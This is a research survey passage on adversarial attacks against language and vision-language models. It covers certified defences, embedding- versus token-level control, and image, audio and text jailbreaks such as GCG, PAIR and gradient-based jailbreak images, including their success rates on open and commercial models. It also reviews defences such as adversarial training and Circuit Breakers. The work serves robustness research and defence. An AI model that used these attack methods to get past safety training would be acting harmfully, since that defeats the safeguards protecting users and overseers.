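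On the news articles, the classifier's ordinary accuracy was 74.8%. The method certified correct answers for 38.8% of articles against one edit and 13.9% against two. The exhaustive check showed that 62.1% could withstand any single edit, so the method missed more than a third of the robust cases. But it took about a hundredth of a second per article, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

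The method greatly reduces accuracy. On sentences from film reviews, the same kind of network scored 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with the constraint. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. The method also covers only convolutional networks that take individual characters as input. Modern language models are transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and their tokenisers merge characters before the network processes them.

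Randomised smoothing works with transformers because it uses only their predictions. Huang and colleagues randomly delete tokens instead of adding noise to pixel values, then classify many shortened copies of the text and take a majority vote. If each token is deleted with probability p and an attacker replaces r tokens, all the replaced tokens are deleted with probability p^r. When that happens, the remaining text could also have come from the original, so the attacker can lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most 1 − p^r.

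If that share was 99%, the label keeps its majority as long as p^r is above 0.51. The certificate then covers 6 replacements at a deletion rate of 90% and 66 at 99%. Such rates make a short text unreadable but may leave a long one readable. A 500-token article at a 90% deletion rate and a 5,000-token article at 99% both keep about 50 tokens.

If a sample of 50 tokens is enough to identify the topic with the same vote share at any text length, the certified number of replacements grows in proportion to length. For independent tokens, the number of changes an attacker needs grows only as the square root of length. The two results are consistent because a classifier can rely on a small sample of a text only when the text is redundant.

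*AdaptDel* uses this by raising the deletion rate with length. Huang and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa, an earlier transformer for text classification, on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news. The average certified distance was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only about four or five more edits, because each additional edit to a text of a few hundred tokens multiplies the number of possible results by roughly ten million.

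Smoothing requires many runs of the model, which takes a lot of compute for large language models. *AdaptDel* used 5,000 shortened copies of each text in its tests. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a test that needs less compute and is calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. The guarantee then holds only on average. The expected share of inputs that the test approves even though an attack has changed the answer stays below a chosen limit.

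On ImageNet photographs, with that limit set to 5%, 56.1% of inputs passed the faster test, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. The faster test took 51 model runs per image instead of 2,000. The method also applies to token insertions and deletions, and the researchers propose it for language models.

An average guarantee is weaker when attackers can choose which inputs to alter, because they can look for cases where the test fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues require the unaltered input to come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. The certificates for individual texts don't need that assumption. But they too protect only texts within a few edits of some original, so they don't limit what an attacker can achieve with a prompt written from scratch.

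## Experiments comparing control through embeddings and through tokens

Language models allow a more direct test of dimension than image classifiers do, because a researcher can vary both the number of values the attacker controls and the number of possible outputs. Fort (2023) ran such a test in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, using models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attacker could alter the embeddings of the first few tokens or replace the tokens themselves.

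### The dimension-mismatch hypothesis

Fort hypothesizes that image classifiers are easy to attack because the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the output has. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, but choosing one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits. With so few classes, the regions of every class can border one another. A model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 makes a choice that takes about 1,560 bits. If the attacker controls less than that, Fort argues, the regions for different continuations will generally not border one another.

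To turn this into a prediction, suppose the attacker controls one embedding.

1. The embedding has d numbers with p bits each, so the attacker controls dp bits.
2. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits.
3. Let κ, the attack multiplier, be the number of output tokens that one embedding can fix. The attacker then determines κ·log₂V output bits.
4. Let χ, the attack resistance, be the number of input bits needed to determine one output bit. Then dp = χ·κ·log₂V, or

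κ = dp / (χ·log₂V).

If χ is the same for every model, κ grows in proportion to the embedding width d. For random target texts, χ can't be much below 1, because there must be enough different inputs to produce all the targets. This counting argument doesn't determine how far above 1 χ should be, or whether it should be the same in different models.

### Forcing random text with one embedding

In each trial, Fort drew random tokens for both the context and the target, so the model couldn't predict any of the target from patterns in ordinary language. An optimiser then adjusted the attacked embeddings for up to 300 steps to make the target the model's most likely continuation. Fort recorded the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%.

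| Model | Parameters | Width d | Output tokens per embedding, κ | Input bits per output bit, χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |

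The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from one model, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Fort varied the number of attacked embeddings, a, and the fraction f of each embedding's numbers that the attacker could change. In some trials, the same change had to force n different targets, one after each of n contexts. Across 12 settings, the longest target the attacker could force was close to κ·f·a/n. Halving the attacker's dimensions therefore had about the same effect as doubling the amount of output to control.

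The comparison between models is weaker evidence. From the smallest Pythia to the largest, width grows fivefold and κ about fourfold, but the number of parameters also grows fortyfold. The largest model is wider than the 1.4-billion-parameter one but harder to control, with one embedding fixing 105 tokens instead of 128. Width alone doesn't determine κ, since three models with a width of 2,048 have κ values of 43, 78 and 128.

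The value of χ also depends on how one counts the input bits. Fort stored each number in 16 bits. Storing the same numbers in 32 bits would double χ even if the attacker controlled the same number of output tokens.

In the 70-million-parameter model, the attack was equally strong with up to 100 random tokens between the attacked embedding and the target. With 2,000 tokens in between, one embedding still controlled about eight output tokens.

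### Replacing tokens instead

Fort then attacked the same 70-million-parameter model by replacing the first tokens of a 40-token context. At each position in order, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target output most likely. Forcing one, two and four output tokens took about 12, 17 and 33 replacements, respectively.

Fort averages these results to about 8 input tokens per output token, but appears to have given the least precise estimate the most weight. The usual weighting, which favours precise estimates, gives about 11.

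A token carries log₂V = 15.6 bits, while an embedding in this model carries 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. (One passage of the paper mistakenly gives the number of possible embeddings as 2²⁰⁴⁸ instead of 2⁸¹⁹², but the prediction uses the right figure.) If each bit of input controls the same amount of output in both cases, a token should control 15.6/8,192, or 0.0019, times as much output as an embedding. The measured ratio was 0.005, or 0.004 with the usual weighting, so tokens controlled two to three times as much as predicted.

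The attacker needed about 8 input bits per output bit (χ) when changing tokens, compared with 22 when changing embeddings. An embedding has about 525 times as many bits as a token, so a prediction within a factor of three is a success for such a simple theory. Fort suggests that tokens are more efficient because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors. The model may also not use all 16 bits of each number in an embedding. If it used only about six, the two values of χ would match. Both values could fall with a better search, since the token search never revised an earlier choice and the embedding search stopped after 300 steps.

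Fort set no limit on the size of the change to an embedding and left size-limited changes to future work. The experiments therefore measure how much an attacker can control with a given number of dimensions. The theorems about nearby errors concern small changes to ordinary inputs, and the experiments don't show that such changes are enough. A vector that forces 100 random tokens could be far from the embedding of any real token.

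### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied nearly the same problem in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, but their purpose was to compress text. They put one trainable vector in front of a text and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjusted the vector until the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. *Memory Tokens* (2025) uses the same procedure to store sentences.

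With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by almost the same amount in both cases, about 4,900 bits for book text and 4,500 bits for random words. A vector can hold more tokens of ordinary text because the model can already predict much of it.

These experiments also provide a check on Fort's multipliers. For random words, the longest texts were 65, 72 and 139 tokens in the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, while Fort's multipliers are 36, 70 and 128. The token counts are similar to Fort's multipliers for the larger two models, but a random word usually spans several tokens, so each token is easier to predict than Fort's. Fort's attack therefore controlled more bits in these two models, though its threshold for success was less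 demanding.

Dividing the bits in a vector by the bits of random text it held gives a second estimate of attack resistance.

| Model | Width d | Bits in the vector | Bits of random text held | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 12,288 | 501 | 24.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 16,384 | 630 | 26.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1,108 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 2,265 | 14.5 |
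| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 49,152 | 3,383 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 4,541 | 14.4 |

(Kuratov and colleagues treat the last two models as equally wide, but the 3-billion-parameter model's published width is 3,072.)

Within the Llama family, the amount of text a vector can hold is almost exactly proportional to its width, as the hypothesis predicts. But a Llama vector holds twice as much as a Pythia vector of the same width. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of training. They also found that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors. In the smallest Llama model, one vector held 512 tokens and sixteen held 7,168.

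Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that a model's depth also affects how many tokens one vector can reproduce. They cut the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model down to its first few layers and retrained it briefly. One vector could reproduce 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The width was the same each time, so a theory based only on input and output dimensions can't explain the increase. The full Llama 3.1 model, which is equally wide, reached 1,438.

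Tarasov and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which the model had to generate the text by itself. In the earlier experiments, it received the correct preceding tokens at every step. Without them, a mistake in the first or second token usually made everything after it wrong, so the researchers lengthened the text one token at a time and continued only while the model reproduced it perfectly. Llama 3.1 averaged 1,438 tokens under this rule, slightly below the original 1,568.

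All these capacities are lower bounds that depend on the search. When Tarasov and colleagues changed how the optimiser represented the vector, the number of tokens it could store for one small model, SmolLM2, rose from 335 to 957. Much less fits when the search is very short. *GradMem* (2026) trains a model to store a text in one or two optimisation steps, but the smallest Llama 3.2 model could then hold only 8 tokens in one vector after one step and 32 after two, at 95% accuracy.

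Forcing a model to produce a text also disrupts the rest of its behaviour. Placing a vector for the question in front of the question lowered Llama 3.1's score on completing descriptions of events from 61.9% to about 41%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. An attacker who wants a model to do a complicated task, rather than recite a fixed text, may therefore have much less control than these capacities suggest.

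The vectors that make a model produce a given text are scattered. Tarasov and colleagues found that separate searches for the same text ended at vectors far apart and nearly at right angles. *CoRoVA* (2025) reports that a small change to such a vector often makes the model produce completely different text. Vectors that produce many different outputs lie close together in this part of the space, but it is not known how close they are to ordinary inputs.

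### Attacks on models trained to refuse

Most attackers want a model to comply with a request it has learned to refuse, not to output a particular string of random tokens. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that changing embeddings made open models comply more efficiently than text attacks or retraining did. Their attack also recovered information that the models were supposed to have unlearned.

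*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared the running times of text and embedding attacks. It tested 33 open models on 300 harmful requests, using six text attacks that together tried 727 prompts per request. The text attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end chip, while an embedding attack took about five seconds.

The success of embedding attacks predicted the success of text attacks well, with a correlation of up to 0.87. But asking the harmful questions without any attack ranked the models even more accurately when there were at least 50 questions, so the correlation isn't strong evidence that the two kinds of attack exploit the same weakness.

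An attacker who can only send text can't use a successful embedding directly. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) tested replacing the optimised embedding with the closest real tokens. The attack stopped working because the optimised embedding lost its effect when moved as far as those tokens.

### Training against embedding attacks

If the two kinds of attack exploit the same weakness, training a model to resist embedding changes should also protect it against text attacks. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each harmful request in training, they searched for small changes to all its token embeddings that made a harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway. Each embedding could move by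 at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length.

Each embedding attack took 10 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for an earlier method that trained on GCG's text attacks. Every model fine-tuned with embedding attacks became more robust to text attacks on average. The same fine-tuning without embedding attacks gave no improvement, so the improvement came from the attacks.

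Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated the training on six models. The table shows how often two attacks, GCG and PAIR, succeeded before and after the training. GCG adds optimised tokens, and in PAIR another language model keeps rewriting the request. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older OpenAI model.

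| Model | GCG | PAIR | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

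The protection clearly carries over to text, but it makes models much less useful. Fu and Wang made this drop in usefulness smaller for Vicuna and Mistral by adding a term that evens out the embedding matrix, though Llama 3.1 became less useful. Their version also gave the training on attacks a fifth of its usual weight, which could explain part of the improvement.

It is not obvious why the protection carries over. If two token embeddings have the same length and are roughly at right angles, they are about 1.41 times that length apart, so replacing a token moves its embedding at least 14 times as far as the changes used in training. Fu and Wang proved a related result for a simplified transformer that learns linear relationships from examples in its prompt. Their upper bound on its error under attack falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger. But this model's inputs are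 continuous, so the proof doesn't cover replacing one token with another. The protection may carry over because small changes to every embedding in a prompt add up to an effect inside the model like that of replacing a few tokens.

Training on embedding changes is less effective against attacks that rewrite the whole request. *MixAT* (2025) tested a range of attacks and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded with at least one of them. For the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, this share was 100% without a defence, about 70% after training on embedding changes alone, and 77.5% after training on paraphrases alone. Training on embedding changes applied to paraphrased requests reduced it to 15%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, embedding training reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but left PAIR's at about 70%, unlike in Fu and Wang's test of Llama 3.1. Embedding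 training has also been practical for larger models, including one with 32 billion parameters in *MixAT*.

Training with embedding attacks doesn't always beat simpler methods. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on a fixed set of injected texts, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on one test. The rate was between 2.2% and 7.0% for six versions of training with embedding attacks.

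### Counting bits of control

An attacker's control over an input, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs the attacker can choose from. If an attacker can change each value in a 224-by-224 colour image by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, each value has 17 options, or 4.09 bits. This ignores values too close to the minimum or maximum to change that much. The table compares control through the image with control through two other channels.

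| What the attacker controls | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Image, ±8 levels per value | 150,528 × log₂17 | about 615,000 |
| One embedding of width 4,096 | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,304 | 20 × log₂50,304 | about 312 |

By this count, the image gives the attacker nearly 2,000 times as much control as the 20 tokens. With a χ of 20, the attacker could use the image to dictate almost 2,000 output tokens, but could fix only two or three with the 20 input tokens at the rate Fort measured.

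The count greatly overstates the difference in usable control, because the language model never receives the pixels directly. An image encoder first turns them into a limited number of vectors, and the attacker can produce only the vectors that permitted images produce. Networks also barely respond to most small random changes, so an enormous number of permitted images produce almost the same vectors. The language model then uses only part of the information those vectors could carry, as the ratios of 14 to 30 for a single vector show.

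Some encoders convert an image into discrete tokens, which puts a hard limit on how much information they can pass on. For example, 128 tokens chosen from a list of 4,096 can carry at most 1,536 bits. Not all of those bits give useful control. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026), attacks that failed to change a classifier's answer still changed about 125 of the 128 tokens on average.

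The comparison also depends on the length of the text. About 39,400 freely chosen tokens carry as many bits as the image, and an attacker who controls a long document may have that many. Even 20 tokens carry far more bits than needed to specify a short output, such as starting an answer with "yes" instead of a refusal. In that case, the image's main advantage may be that an attacker can search it in small steps. Measuring how much that helps requires attacking complete image-and-text systems.

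## Attack cost measured on systems that take images, audio and text

An image gives an attacker far more bits of control than a short piece of text, but the difficulty of an attack also depends on the access the attacker needs, the number of gradient steps or queries, how large and visible the change is, how often the attack succeeds, and whether the result works on other models. An attack that always succeeds for someone with the model's weights may be useless against a commercial chatbot. The goal matters too, because making a model describe a dog as a train takes less control than making it write a particular paragraph.

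### Images and text on the same language models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared attacks through images and text when chatbots that accept images were new. They tried to make open chat models respond to harmless conversations with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. They had full access to the weights and used two of the leading text attacks of the time, adding no more than 30 tokens. On Vicuna, a model fine-tuned to avoid such output, the better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time.

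They then attacked systems that pass images to a language model, including two built on Vicuna. Every image attack succeeded within 500 gradient steps. The changes to the images had no size limit, but their average ℓ2 size was only 0.86 to 3.91, depending on the system. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images are 224 pixels wide, that is about 0.6 to 2.6 brightness levels per value.

The text attacks failed largely because their search methods were weak. Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find prompts that made an older model, GPT-2, produce certain rare tokens, then checked whether the text attacks could find any prompt that did the same. The better attack succeeded in 11% of these cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The researchers conjectured that stronger text attacks would also work on chat models.

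The GCG attack appeared the following month. In Fu and Wang's tests, it succeeded on most harmful requests to Vicuna. Getting a model to comply with a harmful request is a different goal from getting it to produce a toxic phrase, but text was clearly much less secure than the 2023 comparison suggested.

Defences against text attacks have also done badly against persistent attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original tests, reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences.

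### Images that become tokens

Some models turn images into discrete tokens, so researchers can use them to separate the effect of continuous input from the effect of visual input. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studies Chameleon, a Meta model that converts each image into 1,024 tokens and reads them alongside the text. The attacker can still change the pixels in small steps, but the last stage of the conversion rounds each vector to the nearest entry in a fixed list, and rounding has no useful gradient.

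The researchers replaced this stage with a smooth approximation and looked for images that made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with requests it normally refused. They succeeded on 71.3% of requests, compared with 63.8% for the text attack GCG and 2.5% with no attack. By their estimate, a successful image attack took a little over a third of the computation of a successful text attack. The image attack could also alter 1,024 tokens while GCG added 20, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of small steps.

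The 71.3% success rate also depends on the approximation. It fell to 47.5% with the real tokeniser restored. A second version of the image attack, which had reached 70.0% with its own approximation, fell to zero. GCG, the text attack, did better than the image attacks on the unmodified model because its text doesn't go through the image tokeniser.

Rounding gives much less protection when the attacker only wants wrong answers. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, a language model that read images as tokens answered 66.9% of questions about ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 10.0% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 and to 6.4% under changes of up to 4/255.

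Everything before the rounding step is continuous, so an attacker can use gradients to push the vectors far enough that they round to different tokens. The attacker needs only the tokeniser, not the language model, which typically has 10 to 100 times as many parameters. In published examples, such attacks made the system describe an altered photograph of fruit as a dog and one of a train as a panda.

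### Audio

Sound is also a high-dimensional continuous input. At the usual 16,000 samples per second, ten seconds of speech contain about as many numbers as a 224-by-224 colour image. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, transcribed them as any phrase they chose. The attack used the model's weights and succeeded every time. It took about an hour per recording on one consumer graphics chip, and the added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the original. The altered recordings did not fool DeepSpeech when played through a speaker.

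Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser that is robust to random noise. Adding sound 35 to 45 decibels quieter than the speech was enough to ruin its transcripts or make it output a sentence the attacker chose. As with images, robustness to random noise didn't provide robustness to deliberately chosen changes. The experiments tested only transcription, which is easier to attack than the behaviour of a chatbot that listens to speech.

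### Images that work on only one model

Adversarial examples made for one image classifier often work on others, but images that make one language model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse have often failed on other models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They always found an image that worked on the model they attacked in fewer than 500 gradient steps. Finding one image that worked on eight models at once took about as many steps. But these images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

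Transfer improved only between nearly identical models. When two models had the same initial weights and one had some additional training data, an image made for the first raised the second's score for harmful compliance from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model's own score was about 87.5%. An image optimised on eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as a direct attack, except when the target had been trained in a different sequence of stages.

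Rando and colleagues compared how well adversarial images and text transfer between models. Images made for the smaller Chameleon model never succeeded on the larger one. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a different design, the images raised the success rate only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while text made with GCG raised it to as much as 41.3%.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposed an explanation based on high-dimensional geometry. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input, but the second's internal vectors are a randomly rotated version of the first's.

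1. A change to the input has the same effect on both networks, because they compute the same function.
2. An attacker can also change the first network's internal vector, which has H numbers. If the output is the product of this vector with a weight vector w, the most effective change points along w.
3. The same change to the second network's internal vector has an effect that is smaller by a factor of cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of w.
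4. In H dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√H in size. For H = 4,096, the second network therefore feels only about 1.6% of the effect, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

High dimension therefore protects the second network, for the same reason that a random step rarely fools a classifier. As expected, Gupta and colleagues found that changes to the pixels transferred well between ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seeds, while changes to internal layers mostly didn't.

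It is less clear that this explains the failures with images, since all the models take pixels as input. Gupta and colleagues argue that to a language model trained on text, the vectors from an image encoder are more like a change to its internal state than like an input. In support, they found that image attacks did transfer between models whose internal vectors were closely aligned. Text attacks optimised on two models had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others.

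The failures may also partly reflect the attack methods. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, optimised a single image on several models at once and report that it also worked on model designs they hadn't used in the optimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim that transferable images don't exist.

### Wrong captions on commercial models

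Images that cause a wrong description transfer much better, probably because the attacker only has to make the image encoder produce the output it would give for a different picture, and doesn't have to control the language model. Commercial developers keep their encoders secret, but open encoders such as CLIP seem to have learned features similar enough for attackers to use them as substitutes.

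Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, altered 100 photographs using four open encoders, without querying the commercial models during the search. With ℓ∞ changes of 16/255, GPT-6 Astra gave the altered photographs a description resembling that of the target picture 60% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97%. Each image took 300 optimisation steps, but even with 100 the attack outperformed an earlier method, M-Attack, with 500.

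The success rates are approximate. Other runs in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, gave 68% to 69% for GPT-6 Astra. Adding two more open models to the search raised the rates for the two GPT-6 models in the main test to 73% and 75%.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran a similar test on slightly older models. With no queries to the target, their attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using 121 queries per image to find its most sensitive parts added only four to six percentage points. Access to the target therefore helped little, but the size of the change to the image mattered a great deal. The first three rows of the table are for the version with queries.

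| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | at most 5% | 70% |
| GPT-6 models (Zhao and colleagues) | at most 20% | 44–51% | about 60% |

Attackers with access to the weights need much smaller changes. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attacked three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 gradient steps per image. As the limit on the change to each value rose from 0.002 to 0.005, or roughly 0.5 to 1.3 brightness levels, the models' descriptions went from keeping their meaning to being clearly degraded. A change of 16/255 is 12 to 31 times as large. But any damage to the description counted as success in the attacks on open models, while the attacks on commercial models were meant to produce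 a particular wrong description. Saving the altered image as an ordinary file could also remove part of such a small change.

The high success rates on commercial models also depend on lenient scoring. Both studies count an attack as successful when an automated similarity score reaches 0.3. People who checked 300 of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results agreed with the automated verdict 93.7% of the time, so most of the captions had moved towards the target. But when the researchers required a score of 0.7, the success rates for the version with queries fell to 45% on GPT-5, 40% on Gemini and 11% on Claude. Zhao and colleagues also checked for keywords describing the target picture, and found that all the keywords matched in only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions and 48% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. The attacker can usually change the subject of a description but has much less control over the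 details.

Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test but 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra in Zhao and colleagues' test. For Claude, the rate rose from 9% on Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different judges and settings, but that probably doesn't entirely explain changes this large.

Some attacks also work less well outside the study that introduced them. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports targeted success rates of up to 79% on older commercial models. When Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on three newer ones, it succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time. They had to replace some unreleased reference images, which could account for part of the drop.

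Extra reasoning hasn't protected models much. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98% of images against o3, an older OpenAI model that reasons about pictures before it answers. The model sometimes detected odd visual patterns but still described the attacker's picture.

### What defences have achieved

Adversarial training of the image encoder has the clearest measured benefit. The work on discrete tokenisers left the language model unchanged and trained only the tokeniser's encoder, so that altered images produced nearly the same vectors as the originals. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of questions about images.

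| Size of changes in training | Unaltered images | 2/255 attack | 4/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

The weakest training recovered most of the available robustness and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.4 points. The training needs no labels, and the trained encoder can replace the original in any system that used it. Adversarially training a whole classifier gave better robustness on the task it was trained for, but the resulting tokeniser worked badly on other tasks. On a test of matching images with text, it reduced accuracy without an attack from 71.8% to 15.2%, whereas training the encoder alone reduced it to 60.4%.

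These tests used perturbations of at most 4/255, while the attacks on commercial models work best at 16/255. A robust encoder might still stop many of those larger attacks, since they rely on different encoders responding alike, but the tests didn't include perturbations that large.

Simpler defences resize the image, add noise, compress it or reduce the number of brightness levels. These can disrupt an attack that doesn't account for them, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attack adapted to them can succeed. An ImageNet classifier protected by random resizing and padding fell to 0% accuracy under changes of about 8/255 once the attack allowed for the randomness. Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness, but for large images the guarantee covers only small ℓ∞ changes.

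A defence inside the language model can protect more than one input channel. Rando and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful output. Its developers had used only text attacks in this training, but it also protected against image attacks. Their success rate fell from about 70% to between 0% and 3.8%, even when the researchers optimised new images against the protected model with the approximate tokeniser in place. The success rate of GCG, a text attack, fell from 63.8% to 10.0%.

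Other protections made for text don't carry over to images. Language models assign low probability to GCG's strings, so a filter can flag them, but the model assigned higher probability to the tokens produced from the adversarial images than to those from ordinary images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training on text doesn't fully protect models when an image conveys harmful intent through its meaning.

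### Costs by channel

None of these studies compared images, audio and text on the same commercial model, so the costs in the table come from different targets and goals.

| Channel | What is continuous | Who can compute gradients | Measured cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, passed on as vectors | Pixels and vectors | Anyone with the weights; others can use substitute encoders | With weights: up to 500 steps for 100% success. Without: 300 steps on substitutes and no queries for 60–97% success at a loosely matching wrong caption | Strong with weights; moderate for wrong captions on commercial models; mixed for transfer of images that overcome refusals |
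| Image, passed on as tokens | Everything before the rounding step | Anyone with the weights, using an approximation for rounding | Question answering falls from 66.9% to 6.4% at 4/255; 47.5% success against refusals with the real tokeniser | Moderate, from a few open models |
| Audio | The sound wave | Anyone with the weights | About an hour per recording in 2018, for 100% success at a chosen transcript | Strong for open speech recognisers; weak for chatbots |
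| Text | Nothing the attacker can type | Anyone with the weights, but only as a guide to which tokens to try | About 100 steps with 512 trial runs each, for 63.8% success on Chameleon | Strong, including for adaptive attacks on defended models |
| Embeddings | The whole input | Only someone running the model | About five seconds per request in tests by Beyer and colleagues | Strong for open models; no direct use through a text interface |
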